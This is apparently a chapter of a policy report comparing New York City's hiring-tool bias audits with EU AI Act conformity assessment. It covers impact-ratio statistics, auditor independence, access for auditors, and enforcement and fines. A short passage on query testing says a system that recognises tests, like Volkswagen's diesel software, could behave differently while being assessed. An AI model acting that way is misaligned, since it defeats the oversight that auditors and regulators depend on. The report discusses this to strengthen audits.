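Companies still made bold claims about their results. One dashboard, based entirely on test data, marked every result green. One auditor announced that tools had "passed" its standards even though it did not know the sex or race of the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no audit in which this auditor failed a tool on anything.

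### Small groups

DCWP has not set a test of statistical significance, and the rule does not require margins of error. In the example above, with 800 known applicants and no missing data, a standard 95% confidence interval for B's ratio of 0.84 runs from about 0.72 to 0.99, so the auditor cannot rule out either a serious gap or almost no gap.

Smaller groups make this much worse, as another model audit in DCWP's rule shows. It covers 168 applicants whom a tool scored for "culture fit", and two of its 14 combined groups have only four members. Three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men scored above the median, so their rate of 75% is the joint highest. If the fourth man had also scored above the median, their rate would have been 100% and every other group's ratio would have fallen by about a quarter. The ratio for Hispanic men, for example, would have fallen from 1.00 to 0.75.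 A summary of the rule on the legal website JD Supra warns readers to treat ratios from such small samples with caution.

The formula also tends to exaggerate differences, because it compares each group with the group that did best. Suppose a fair tool gives every applicant a 50% chance of selection, and each of the 14 combined groups has 100 applicants. By chance alone, the best group will typically have a selection rate of about 58% and the worst about 42%, so the lowest ratio will be roughly 0.7. An auditor who applied the four-fifths rule would conclude that the tool had a problem.

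The 2% exemption does little to keep unreliable ratios out of audits. The four Pacific Islander men were 2.4% of the sample of 168, so the auditor could not have omitted their ratio. But in a pooled audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could omit the ratio for a group of 1,900, which is large enough for a fairly precise estimate. An exemption based on the number of people in a group would work better than one based on the group's share of the sample.

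In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) want the city to abolish the exemption. They work for Eticas, a company that carries out bias audits and sells software for complying with the law. They cite census figures showing that women of two or more races make up 1.83% of New York City's population, so auditors could omit the ratio for a group with nearly 130,000 members. The group's counts and rates must still appear, so their claim that the law systematically excludes small groups is too strong, but readers can easily overlook a missing ratio.

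### Pooling

Pooling employers' data solves the problem of small samples, but the combined ratio may not describe any of the employers. Suppose a tool selects 40% of the 500 men and 40% of the 500 women who apply to one firm. At a second firm, it selects 25 of 50 men but only 10 of 50 women, a ratio of 0.40. The second firm can publish the pooled ratio, which is 0.93.

Pooling can also create a gap between men and women where no employer has one. If most men apply to a firm that selects half its applicants, and most women apply to a firm that selects a tenth, the pooled figures will show a large disadvantage for women even if each firm selects men and women at the same rate. An employer with enough applicants could avoid both problems by publishing its own figures next to the pooled ones. The rule does not require this, and Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data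 came from the employer that posted the audit.

The racial make-up of some published samples led Galdon Clavell and González Sendino to suspect that the data did not come from New York City. They would limit audits to the last 12 months and to hiring relevant to the city. That would make the results more relevant but leave smaller employers with even fewer applicants to count.

### The median and the real cut-off

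The scoring rate compares the groups at the median, but few employers interview half of all applicants. In the earlier example of the Manhattan office, recruiters open only the twenty highest-ranked files. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and 100 of each score above the median. The published impact ratio is 1.00. The top twenty could still consist of 17 men and three women, and the impact ratio at that cutoff would be 0.18.

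Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, who work for Holistic AI, a company that carries out such audits, studied this weakness in *Local Law 144* (2023), before enforcement began. They found that the measure in DCWP's first draft, which compared the groups' average scores, almost never signalled bias. They considered the median an improvement but still not enough. In one of their examples, two groups have the same average and median of 50, but their standard deviations are 6 and 14. A cut-off of 60 lets through about 5% of the first group and 24% of the second. The ratio between the two groups' rates is therefore 1 at the median but about 0.2 at the cut-off.

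They propose looking at every possible cut-off. For each share *p* of applicants that an employer might reject, let *D*(*p*) be the group's impact ratio at that cut-off, and let *π*(*p*) be the weight given to that cut-off. They then calculate two measures:

AucDI = ∫₀¹ *D*(*p*) *π*(*p*) d*p*

PfDI = ∫₀¹ **1**[*D*(*p*) ≥ 0.8] *π*(*p*) d*p*

The term in bold equals 1 if the ratio is at least 0.8, and 0 otherwise. With equal weights, AucDI is the group's average impact ratio over all cut-offs, and PfDI is the share of cut-offs at which the group meets the four-fifths rule. An auditor who knows roughly how selective the employer is can give more weight to the relevant cut-offs.

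Filippi and colleagues tested these measures on data from a recruitment company that had scored 77,460 candidates with ten models and used a cut-off of 50 out of 100. They looked at sex and ethnicity for each model, giving twenty cases. In sixteen, the median and the company's real cut-off gave the same result under the four-fifths rule. In three, the ratio was below 0.8 only at the real cut-off, and in one it was below 0.8 only at the median. For one model, people of two or more races had a ratio of 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the real cut-off.

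The evidence for the new measures is mixed. If 0.8 is the threshold for them too, AucDI misses two of the three hidden gaps. PfDI detects all three, but it also flags Asian candidates in the fourth case, where their ratio at the real cut-off was 0.91, above the threshold. Filippi and colleagues recommend that the auditor calculate the ratio at the employer's cut-off when it is fixed. That ratio is also easier to explain to a job applicant than a measure based on an integral. The new measures are more useful for a vendor whose customers choose different cut-offs.

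When a tool gives only a few possible scores, the choice of cut-off can also reverse the apparent direction of bias. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, researchers had a language model rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs from 1 to 5. The median was 4, so only applicants with a 5 scored above it. At that cut-off, Black and Hispanic applicants did better than white applicants. White applicants did better when the researchers also counted scores of 4, and the groups were nearly equal when they included scores of 3 as well. These estimates were imprecise.

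### Groups and questions the audit leaves out

The required audit does not cover age, disability or pregnancy, and almost all the auditors in Gerchick and colleagues' sample covered only the required groups. A video-interview tool could mark down people with a stammer, for example, and the audit would not show it. Adding age would be fairly simple if employers collected it. Disability is harder because many applicants do not disclose one, and different disabilities affect a tool very differently. A single ratio for all disabled applicants might hide these differences, so testers would probably also need to try the tool with people who have particular disabilities.

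The audit also doesn't measure whether the tool can identify good workers. A program that shortlisted people at random would be useless for that, but its ratios would be close to 1, given enough applicants. Like any form of demographic parity, the ratio can't show whether a gap between groups comes from bias in the tool or a real difference between the applicants, or whether two groups with equal rates got them for good reasons.

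One way to investigate the cause is to repeat the old résumé experiments on the tool itself. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, the researchers made eight versions of each real application, with names and pronouns that suggested different races and sexes, and had eight language models rate them. The models generally rated versions with women's names moderately higher than those with men's names, and versions with Black, Hispanic and Asian names moderately higher than those with white names. Differences in qualifications cannot explain this, because everything else in the application stayed the same.

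A model that is not given names will pass a name test, even if it gives lower scores for a language or college that is more common in one group. *AgentFairBench (2026)*, a set of tests for discrimination by AI agents, recommends reporting impact ratios together with how often changing the name reverses a decision, and any difference in scores that was too small to reverse one.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino add two criticisms from their own work as auditors. The audit covers only the tool's output, so it does not show who was hired after interviews with recruiters and managers. Auditors also depend on data supplied by the company they are auditing. They suggest that regulators examine a small random sample of audited tools in depth, running each system together with its developers and auditors to check that the data was genuine. This would act as a deterrent and cost less than examining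 every tool. They also favour wider measurement throughout the hiring process. Their company sells a more comprehensive product that offers this, but their points about the limits of the ratio are correct.

### The case for a crude figure

The impact ratio still has practical advantages over more refined measures. An auditor can calculate it without seeing the model. As Galdon Clavell and González Sendino acknowledge, it also doesn't require "true labels" showing which applicants would have been good at the job. Employers rarely have those labels for people they never hired. Employment lawyers already know the measure, and a small employer can afford it.

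A compulsory formula also stops a vendor from trying many measures and publishing only the most flattering one, which is a risk when the law leaves the choice open, as the AI Act currently does. Filippi and colleagues would prefer auditors to calculate several measures. The city could address both concerns by keeping the single ratio compulsory and adding a second one, calculated at the employer's actual cut-off.

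A better formula would not have fixed many of the worst problems in the published audits either. AucDI calculated from random numbers is as meaningless as an impact ratio calculated from them, and using it would not supply the race of applicants who left the question blank. DCWP could address some of these problems by changing its own rule to prohibit invented scores, require employers with enough applicants to publish their own figures, and ask for a margin of error with every ratio.

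Because the figure is simple and employers must publish the counts behind it, outsiders can check it. Gerchick and colleagues found audits whose stated selection rates did not match the numbers of applicants in the same table. DCWP's model audit of a CV-screening tool also contains inconsistent figures. Its table by race shows 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants selected, which gives a ratio of 0.97, but its table by race and sex shows 172 of 395, which gives 0.84.

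## Who the assessors are: independence, competence and access

An outsider can check the arithmetic in a published bias audit, but has to trust the auditor about where the data came from and whether any of it is missing. An EU certificate requires more trust, because most of the evidence behind it stays confidential. The EU examines assessors before they start work and supervises them afterwards. New York City only disqualifies auditors who are too close to the tool, and leaves any other checks to the employers and vendors who hire the auditors.

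### How the EU admits a notified body

A certification company that wants to assess the port operator's face-matching system from the earlier example applies to the notifying authority in its home country, the public body that approves and supervises assessors. According to Springlex's *Article 29 Application of a conformity assessment body for notification*, the company must list the procedures and types of AI system it claims competence to assess, and attach an accreditation certificate "where one exists". Without a certificate, it must prove its competence with other documents. The authority may put forward only companies that meet the conditions in Article 31, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 30 Notification Procedure*. The Commission and the other member states then have two weeks to object if the company is accredited, and two months if it is not.

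Accreditation is therefore optional, though Jacobs and colleagues call it the preferred way for a body to show technical competence. The European association of accreditation bodies recommends EN ISO/IEC 17065, a standard for product certifiers, for companies that carry out the Annex VII procedure, because these companies examine technical documentation as well as quality management. For some procedures under the laws on radio equipment and recreational craft, it recommends a standard for auditors of management systems, with extra requirements on product knowledge. Both are general standards for assessors, so the notifying authority still has to make sure that the company understands AI.

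The European Commission's *Article 31* requires notified bodies to be independent and competent. A notified body must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Neither the body nor its staff may help design, develop, market or use high-risk AI systems, and it may not sell consultancy that conflicts with its independence of judgement. A company that advised the face-matching vendor on its documentation could not then certify the vendor's system. The body must always have enough technical, legal and scientific staff with experience of the relevant types of AI and data. It can subcontract work only if it has the expertise to evaluate the subcontractor's work. It also needs liability insurance, unless the state assumes the liability.

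The notifying authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw a body's designation. Under Article 37 of the EU AI Act, the Commission must investigate if there is reason to doubt a body's competence. It can ask the member state to act, and can act itself if the member state does not.

Assessors are approved only for particular kinds of AI. The European Union added a list of codes for these kinds to the Act in July 2026. An assessor of the port's system would need the code for remote biometric identification and probably the one for systems that process images and video. A company with experience only in audio would not qualify. There are codes for regulated products and for the three biometric uses, but none for hiring tools, which notified bodies do not assess. If the Commission extended outside assessment to hiring, it would have to add a code and then wait for companies to qualify.

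### The shortage of notified bodies

Article 35 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of notified bodies. The Commission publishes such lists for EU product law in a database called NANDO. Reports from 2026 suggest that the AI entries will grow slowly. In March, the Dutch accreditation council accredited the German company DEKRA for biometric systems, according to BriefGlance's *EU's AI Watchdog* (2026), which called DEKRA the first body accredited to audit such systems under the Act. Accreditation alone does not allow DEKRA to issue certificates under the Act, because a notifying authority must also notify it.

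Medical devices may have the worst bottleneck. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, complained that almost two years had passed "largely unused" and that designation might not begin until early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and then assess every device that needs it. Team-NB's members would benefit from a faster process, but the trade publication Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* also reports that some member states are late in appointing the authorities that designate notified bodies.

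The Digital Omnibus is meant to speed this up. A company that wants approval under both the AI Act and a product law can submit one application and go through one examination, if the product law has such a procedure. A body designated under several product laws needs to apply only once under the AI Act, and can reuse its existing documents.

Bodies already notified under a product law can also assess the AI in products covered by that law before they have an AI designation. Their existing notification must show that they were checked against the main independence and competence conditions of Article 31, including the one on AI expertise. A body that has only tested lifts may find this hard to show. All these already notified bodies must apply for an AI designation by 28 January 2028.

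The preamble describes this temporary power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end in January 2028, six months before the rules for AI in products start to apply. The article sets only a deadline for applying and does not say that the power ends then. If designations are slow, manufacturers will need the power to continue past that deadline. Under either reading, the power does not help providers of biometric systems outside product law, who will need fully designated bodies from December 2027.

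### New York City's definition of independence

DCWP's rules define an independent auditor as a person or group capable of exercising objective and impartial judgement on everything within the scope of the audit. Three kinds of connection disqualify an auditor:

- it uses, develops or distributes the tool, or has done so in the past;
- it has an employment relationship with the employer or the vendor at any point during the audit;
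- it has a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in either of them during the audit.

An auditor's own fee evidently does not count as a financial interest, since otherwise no paid auditor would qualify. The last two conditions apply only during the audit, so an auditor could sell the vendor unrelated consultancy in March, audit its tool in April and sell more consultancy in May.

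The city does not license or register bias auditors, and it has no professional standard that they must follow. Auditors do not have to know any statistics, although the rules leave them to decide whether an employer has enough data for a "statistically significant" audit. DCWP does not approve auditors in advance, so the definition matters only if someone challenges an audit afterwards.

Gerchick and colleagues found 11 auditors behind the 44 reports they collected. Three firms produced 56% of the reports, with Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group at 20% each and BABL AI at 16%. The researchers could not identify the auditor in 3.4% of the audits. They found a successor for 13 of the 2023 reports, and almost all of these had the same auditor the next year.

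A small market can have an advantage, because auditors who see many tools learn what goes wrong with them. But it means one firm's habits can affect many published results, as DCI's choice of comparison group did. Staff at these firms also write much of the research on how to audit. The critique of the city's median came from Holistic AI, and the most detailed proposal for a better audit came from BABL AI.

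### When the client chooses and pays

In both jurisdictions, the company being assessed usually chooses and pays the assessor. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) classes these hired auditors as second parties. It reserves the term "third-party assessment" for work by people who have no contract with the developer, such as regulators, journalists and university researchers. It also warns of "audit washing", in which an audit makes a system look better than it is.

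The arrangement can cause trouble even when assessors are honest. Suppose a vendor asks three firms for a quote. One wants raw applicant records and interviews with the engineers. Another wants only the records. The third will calculate the ratios from a spreadsheet the vendor has prepared, for half the price. All three can meet New York City's rules, so the vendor has a strong incentive to choose the third. The stricter firms then lose business until they lower their demands.

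Accountants call a client's search for a lenient auditor "opinion shopping". Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, report that little or nothing prevents it in AI auditing, and that a firm with stricter independence rules than the law requires takes a business risk. They all work for BABL AI, which competes in this market, so they are well placed to know but also have an interest in saying that cheap rivals are a problem.

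No tool can fail a New York City audit, but a client can still look for an auditor who accepts old data, picks a convenient comparison group or writes a flattering summary. In the EU, whether the product goes on sale depends on a certificate, so leniency is much more valuable to the client. A provider cannot apply to several notified bodies at once, but it still chooses which one to apply to first.

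### The PIP breast implants

This system has failed badly in the EU. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with a CE mark after the German notified body TÜV Rheinland had approved its quality system. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that PIP was secretly filling many of them with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, but did not test the implants or look at PIP's business records.

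A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to take all necessary steps only once there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. Schmitt then lost her case in Germany, but an appeal court in Paris held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. TÜV Rheinland has maintained that PIP deceived it too.

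TÜV Rheinland was an experienced body under public supervision, so designation alone does not guarantee an effective assessment. Its visits failed because it looked at the documents and processes that PIP had prepared for it. A software vendor could deceive a notified body more easily than PIP did, by submitting one version of a model and selling another. The notified body could guard against this by recording a digital fingerprint of the version it assessed and comparing it with the version customers use.

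EU law now requires notified bodies to visit many medical device manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years. But Annex VII of the AI Act does not require any of a notified body's periodic audits to be unannounced.

### Rotation, assignment, liability and public oversight

Several remedies aim to keep the auditor's fee from influencing the result. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already uses some of them. It requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the same auditor may not serve for more than ten consecutive years. The auditor may not sell the platform related services in the year before or after the audit, and its fee may not depend on the result.

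The auditor must also reach a positive, positive with comments, or negative conclusion. The platform must publish the report and either follow the auditor's recommendations or explain why not. The first reports appeared in late 2024, mostly from large accountancy firms.

These rules are much stricter than New York City's, but platforms still choose their auditors. Hartmann and colleagues pass on a warning that platforms could use their market power against auditors, which critics call "audit capture". The ten-year limit is also long enough for an auditor to earn ten fees before it has to leave. A limit of four or five years would weaken the incentive to please the client, but a new auditor needs time to understand a complicated system, and with only a handful of competent firms, they might just exchange clients.

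| | EU notified body | New York City bias auditor | Digital Services Act auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before starting work | Yes, by a national authority | No | No |
| Consultancy for the client | Banned if it conflicts with the body's judgement | No ban on unrelated work | Related services banned for a year before and after |
| Limit on consecutive years | None | None | Ten |
| Who chooses | Usually the provider | Employer or vendor | Platform |
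| Conclusion | Certificate or refusal | None required | Positive, positive with comments, or negative |

Having a public authority choose the assessor would deal with the conflict more directly, even if the company still paid. The AI Act already does this for the few systems whose outside assessment is the AI Office's responsibility. The Commission entrusts the work to a notified body and can end the arrangement immediately if the work is poor. The provider pays the body but cannot reward it with the next contract. New York City could do something similar if it first decided who is qualified to audit, then kept a list of those auditors and assigned them at random.

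Liability gives an assessor a reason to be careful that does not depend on who hired it. Lam and colleagues list liability for auditors who give false assurance as a possible safeguard. But liability can be uncertain. In the PIP litigation, courts in two countries reached different results about the same company. A rejected job applicant would find liability harder still to establish, because they would have to prove that a better audit would have changed the employer's decision. Clear duties, such as a duty to test the product itself, would make liability easier to establish.

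Financial auditing also has public bodies that supervise the auditors. Cen and Alur mention the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in the United States and the Financial Reporting Council in Britain. Congress created the American board in 2002, after Arthur Andersen had approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning about as much from advising it as from auditing it. The board inspects the work of audit firms and can punish the firms. Michael Power, the accounting scholar quoted earlier, warned of a "regress of mistrust", in which each layer of auditors needs another layer to check it. A public authority that has no clients can end the regress, although it needs funding. For bias audits, inspecting a sample of the files each year would probably be enough.

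### What an assessor can learn from each kind of access

An honest and competent assessor can still reach the wrong conclusion if it has too little access. Cen and Alur compare what an assessor can learn from different kinds of access. The table applies their analysis to a CV-ranking tool and adds documents and past results, which the AI Act and New York City rely on.

| The assessor gets | What it can find out | What it still cannot tell |
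|---|---|---|
| Documents | Which tests the vendor says it ran, and its reasons for the design | Whether the documents are true |
| Past results | How groups of real applicants fared | How the tool would treat other applicants |
| Training data | Gaps, such as too few French CVs | What the model learned from the data |
| Training procedure | What the vendor told the model to optimise | How the finished model behaves |
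| The model's structure, without its trained parameters | Which inputs it uses and how its parts fit together | How much weight each input has |
| Permission to query the model | How it scores any CV the assessor submits | Why it gives that score |
| The trained parameters | The workings of this particular model | Why the developers built it that way |

An assessor cannot tell how a tool behaves from its training data and procedures alone, because the same data can produce many different models. Two versions of a ranking tool could learn from identical CVs and perform equally well overall, yet differ in how they treat women. The assessor therefore needs access to the finished model. Cen and Alur conclude that assessors should at least have "black-box access", meaning they can submit inputs of their choice and see the outputs. Such access does not reveal the vendor's code, and assessors can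 use the same test on different products.

Access to the process still helps auditors find out how a problem arose. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook, which around 2017 gave emotional reactions five times as much weight as "likes" when ranking posts. The company's own data scientists later found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who saw the weights in 2017 could have asked about them at once. Someone who only queried the system might have noticed angrier posts without knowing why.

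New York City does not require that auditors be given any particular access, and Gerchick and colleagues found that audits rarely state what access the auditor had. Some auditors told Groves and colleagues that they had trouble getting the data they needed.

The EU gives notified bodies much more access under Annex VII. But they have to run their own tests only if the provider's tests do not satisfy them, so a notified body could issue a certificate without ever querying the system. It would be safer to require assessors to run at least a few tests of their own in every case.

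### How to read the results of a query

Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 CVs twice, changing only the name from a man's to a woman's. The tool treats both versions alike in 920 cases. In the other 80, it shortlists only the man 52 times and only the woman 28 times. If the name made no difference, the expected split would be 40 to 40, and a split at least as uneven as 52 to 28 would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so the auditor can fairly conclude that the name affects the tool's decisions.

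The tool is assumed to be fair here until the auditor shows otherwise, which Cen and Alur compare to a legal presumption. A regulator could instead presume that a tool is biased until the vendor shows that any gap is smaller than a set limit. The choice matters most when evidence is thin. If the auditor had tested only 50 CVs and found ten differences, six favouring the man and four the woman, neither side could prove its case, so the tool would pass under the first presumption and fail under the second.

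In the EU, the provider has to demonstrate conformity, but following a harmonised standard shifts much of the burden of proof to anyone who disputes it. New York City has no presumption of conformity or non-conformity, because its audit produces a ratio and no pass or fail result.

Such tests are sure to show how a system would behave in practice only if the assessor has the version that customers use and the system cannot recognise a test. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars could recognise official tests and reduced emissions only during them. Cen and Alur therefore go too far when they write that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to a system's behaviour in practice.

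Other researchers, including Stephen Casper and colleagues in their 2024 paper *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, want auditors to have more than query access as a minimum. Gerchick and colleagues favour one of that paper's suggestions, letting auditors run any test they like on the model's internals through a remote connection, without seeing or copying the parameters. For a hiring tool, queries and good applicant records would be a large improvement on current practice. Access to internals matters more for the most capable general-purpose models, because no assessor could test all their possible inputs.

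Hartmann and colleagues would extend access beyond official assessors. The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a route to data from the largest platforms, but the AI Act has no equivalent for high-risk systems. A university team that suspected a ranking tool of bias would have to persuade the vendor or an employer to cooperate. Outside researchers have no client to please, and they may test for harms that the official criteria omit. Vendors could reasonably object to unlimited access, since anyone who can query a ranking tool freely can learn how to write CVs that beat it. Giving approved researchers a limited number of queries would largely meet that objection.

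### An audit modelled on financial auditing

Lam and colleagues propose a "criterion audit", in which an independent auditor decides whether a system meets published criteria derived from a particular law or standard. It has five steps:

1. The auditor finds out what the system does and how the company uses it.
2. The company submits evidence for each criterion, and the auditor forms a preliminary opinion.
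3. The auditor checks that the evidence is genuine, for example by watching the company repeat a calculation.
4. The auditor publishes a report that states which criteria the system met and gives an overall opinion.
5. The system receives a certificate showing whether it passed or failed.

In this version the company runs the tests and the auditor verifies them, much as a financial auditor checks accounts the company has prepared. Lam and colleagues argue that this protects independence, because auditors who run the tests are judging their own work. It also saves money when the company already has an internal audit team. They concede that direct testing may be a better safeguard against rubber-stamping. After PIP, rubber-stamping seems the more serious danger. An auditor can reduce it by repeating a few tests on data the company did not choose.

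Lam and colleagues wrote three groups of criteria for Local Law 144. Eight criteria cover the calculation of impact ratios, including the choice of data and the statistical significance of any gap. Three require the company to make someone responsible for the risk of bias and to show that this person has done the job. The last three require an assessment of how the tool could cause bias. The law requires only the ratios, but they consider the rest necessary for judging whether the ratios mean anything.

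In one example of how the groups work together, a company's risk assessment notes that recruiters mostly contact candidates who appear on the first page of results. The auditor who reads this should tell the colleague checking the ratios, who can then ask whether the company measured who reaches the first page, since a ratio calculated at the median would not show this.

The additional criteria make the audit more expensive than one that covers only the ratios, and an employer gets no legal benefit from paying for them. Readers may also take a pass to mean that the tool is fair, when it shows that the company met the auditor's criteria, most of which concern how carefully the company worked.

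Financial auditors can issue four kinds of opinion, including a "disclaimer", in which the auditor withholds an opinion and explains why. A bias auditor could issue a disclaimer when the client does not know the race of most applicants.

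## Enforcement in the EU and New York City

Neither law is much use if firms can skip the assessment unnoticed. The EU has given national authorities strong powers to find and stop breaches, but its rules for high-risk systems have no enforcement record yet because they do not apply until December 2027. New York City has weaker powers but more than three years of experience with them.

### What EU authorities can find out and order

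Each member state must have at least one market surveillance authority for AI. For AI in a lift or a medical device, this is normally the authority that already supervises the product. Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, and many missed the deadline, which was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. An authority that has been named may still have no staff who can test a ranking tool.

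An authority can start an investigation without a complaint. Under Article 74 of the AI Act, the provider must give the authority full access to the technical documentation and to the training, validation and test data, as far as the authority's tasks require. The authority can demand the source code only if it needs the code to assess conformity and other checks have proved insufficient. The EU's general market surveillance regulation of 2019 adds unannounced inspections and the power to buy samples under a false identity. An inspector could pose as an employer, buy the Toronto vendor's ranking tool and test it on invented CVs, so that the vendor couldn't prepare a special version for the test.

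If an authority suspects that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it follows the procedure in Article 79:

1. It evaluates the system against the Act.
2. If it finds a breach, it orders the firm to correct, withdraw or recall the system within a set period, normally no more than 15 working days.
3. If the firm does not do enough, the authority restricts or bans the system on its national market and informs the Commission and the other member states.
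4. If nobody objects within three months, the other member states must restrict the system too. If somebody objects, the Commission decides whether the ban was justified.

Fifteen working days is not long to retrain and retest a model, so a vendor with a biased tool would probably have to withdraw it in the meantime. Under Article 82, an authority can also order changes to a system that meets all the requirements but still puts people at risk. Following a weak harmonised standard on bias would therefore not fully protect a vendor.

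Article 80 covers providers that have wrongly exempted themselves. If an authority has good reason to doubt an exemption, it evaluates the system. If it finds the system high-risk, it orders the provider to meet all the requirements. The authority can search the EU database for doubtful claims, but the database does not include providers that say their products were never meant for hiring, and those cases may be more serious.

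Anyone who has grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act does not entitle the complainant to a decision. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain the documentation on a high-risk system and ask for technical tests if the documentation is insufficient. These powers could help a good deal with hiring tools, since a product regulator may have no experience of discrimination cases.

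The AI Office's new responsibilities include market surveillance as well as the assessments before sale described earlier. The AI Office would normally supervise a hiring tool that a large model developer sold and based on its own model, but a national authority would supervise the same tool if the Toronto vendor built it on a model licensed from that developer. Two competing hiring tools could therefore have different supervisors, though it makes sense for the AI Office to supervise the developer's own tool because few national authorities could examine such a model alone.

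### How much the EU can fine

Article 99 sets maximum fines in three tiers. In each tier, the limit is the fixed amount or the share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher:

- €35 million or 7% for a prohibited practice, such as using AI to infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons;
- €15 million or 3% for breaching most other duties, including those of providers, deployers and notified bodies;
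- €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities or notified bodies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request.

For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is whichever amount is lower. Authorities must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected, whether the firm acted deliberately and whether it cooperated. Member states decide whether public bodies can be fined.

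The prohibitions have applied since February 2025, and the fines for breaching them since August 2025. The second tier of fines will matter most for an ordinary ranking tool, but no authority can use it against a provider or deployer of a high-risk hiring system before December 2027. Until then, regulators have to rely on other laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation. It restricts decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement, and data protection authorities can fine violators up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

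### What New York City can do

According to DCWP's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, people can report an employer that did not have the required audit done, did not publish the summary or did not give the required notices. Because the law has no pass mark, a poor result is not a violation.

The New York City Council set a maximum penalty of $500 for a first violation and for each additional violation on the same day. Each later violation carries a penalty of $500 to $1,500. Every day an employer uses a tool without a valid audit and a published summary is a separate violation, and so is every failure to give a candidate a required notice. The city recovers the penalties through an administrative tribunal, and its lawyers can ask a court to order compliance.

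Sources disagree on whether DCWP may look for breaches without first receiving a complaint. Wright and colleagues (2024) write in *Null Compliance* that the law does not give DCWP the power to investigate proactively. However, the text does not require it to wait for a complaint, and the State Comptroller, whose audit of DCWP is described below, concluded that proactive enforcement is allowed. The commissioner also has a general power to issue subpoenas, according to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale. DCWP probably could have asked employers how they use their tools, but the city did not give it the staff to do so.

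### The most that one employer could pay

Suppose an employer uses one unaudited ranking tool in Manhattan every day for a year. The penalty for the first day is at most $500, and for each of the other 364 days at most $1,500:

$500 + 364 × $1,500 = $546,500

Wright and colleagues give a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year, which is 365 days at the higher rate. Neither figure includes the notices. If *n* applicants living in the city receive no notice, all of them after the first day, the maximum rises to

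$546,500 + *n* × $1,500

This calculation assumes that the tribunal treats every violation after the first day as "subsequent" and counts one missing notice per applicant. The ordinance requires two notices before use, one that the employer is using a tool and one about the qualifications the tool assesses. If the tribunal counted them separately, the penalty for missing notices would double.

In the EU, the vendor, not the employer, would be liable for a missing conformity assessment. The example therefore assumes that the employer also uses the tool in Paris after December 2027, assigns nobody to oversee it, and never tells applicants about it. Both omissions breach a deployer's duties, so the second tier applies. The table treats them as one infringement.

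| Employer's worldwide turnover | City applicants without notice | EU maximum | New York City maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 million (a small or medium-sized firm) | 100 | €600,000 | $696,500 |
| €100 million | 500 | €15 million | $1,296,500 |
| €2 billion | 2,000 | €60 million | $3,546,500 |

The EU's maximum penalty is many times higher than New York City's for the largest employers but about the same for the smallest, because the EU protects small firms and the city's penalties do not depend on size. Employers can easily avoid the city's penalty for failing to give notice, since DCWP's rules let them publish the notice in the employment section of their website at least ten business days before using the tool.

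Actual penalties would almost certainly be far lower. An EU authority must keep its fines proportionate, and DCWP would have to prove each day of use. An employer's expected penalty also depends on its chance of being caught, which has so far been very small in New York City.

### 18 audits from 391 employers

Late in 2023, about five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for audits and notices as if they were applying for jobs. The students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

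It would be easy to conclude that about 95% of employers were breaking the law, but the data do not support that. The compliance rate is the number of employers that published an audit divided by the number that needed one, and nobody outside the companies knows the second number. If all 391 used covered tools, the rate was 4.6%. If only 80 did, it was 22.5%, and if only the 18 did, it was 100%. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law. They list seven possible explanations for a missing audit or notice:

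- the employer does not use such a tool;
- it uses one but has not heard of the law;
- it has decided that its tool falls outside the law;
- it accepts that the law applies and is still looking for an auditor;
- it has had an audit done and decided that publishing the result is too risky;
- it sends notices by email or post, where the students would not see them;
- it has published the documents somewhere hard to find.

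In the fifth case, the employer has clearly broken the law if it is using the tool. It has probably broken the law in the second and fourth cases, and it has complied in the first and sixth. The third depends on whether the employer is right about its tool, and the seventh on how well hidden the documents are. A website search cannot tell these cases apart, but an official who could ask each employer which hiring software it uses, and how, would resolve most of them.

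The same uncertainty affects the published results. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may explain why they found so few low ratios. An employer with a ratio of 0.6 could change how recruiters use the score, decide that the tool no longer needs an audit, and publish nothing, while one with a good result has little reason to hide it. The published audits may therefore come disproportionately from employers with good results.

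### What the State Comptroller found

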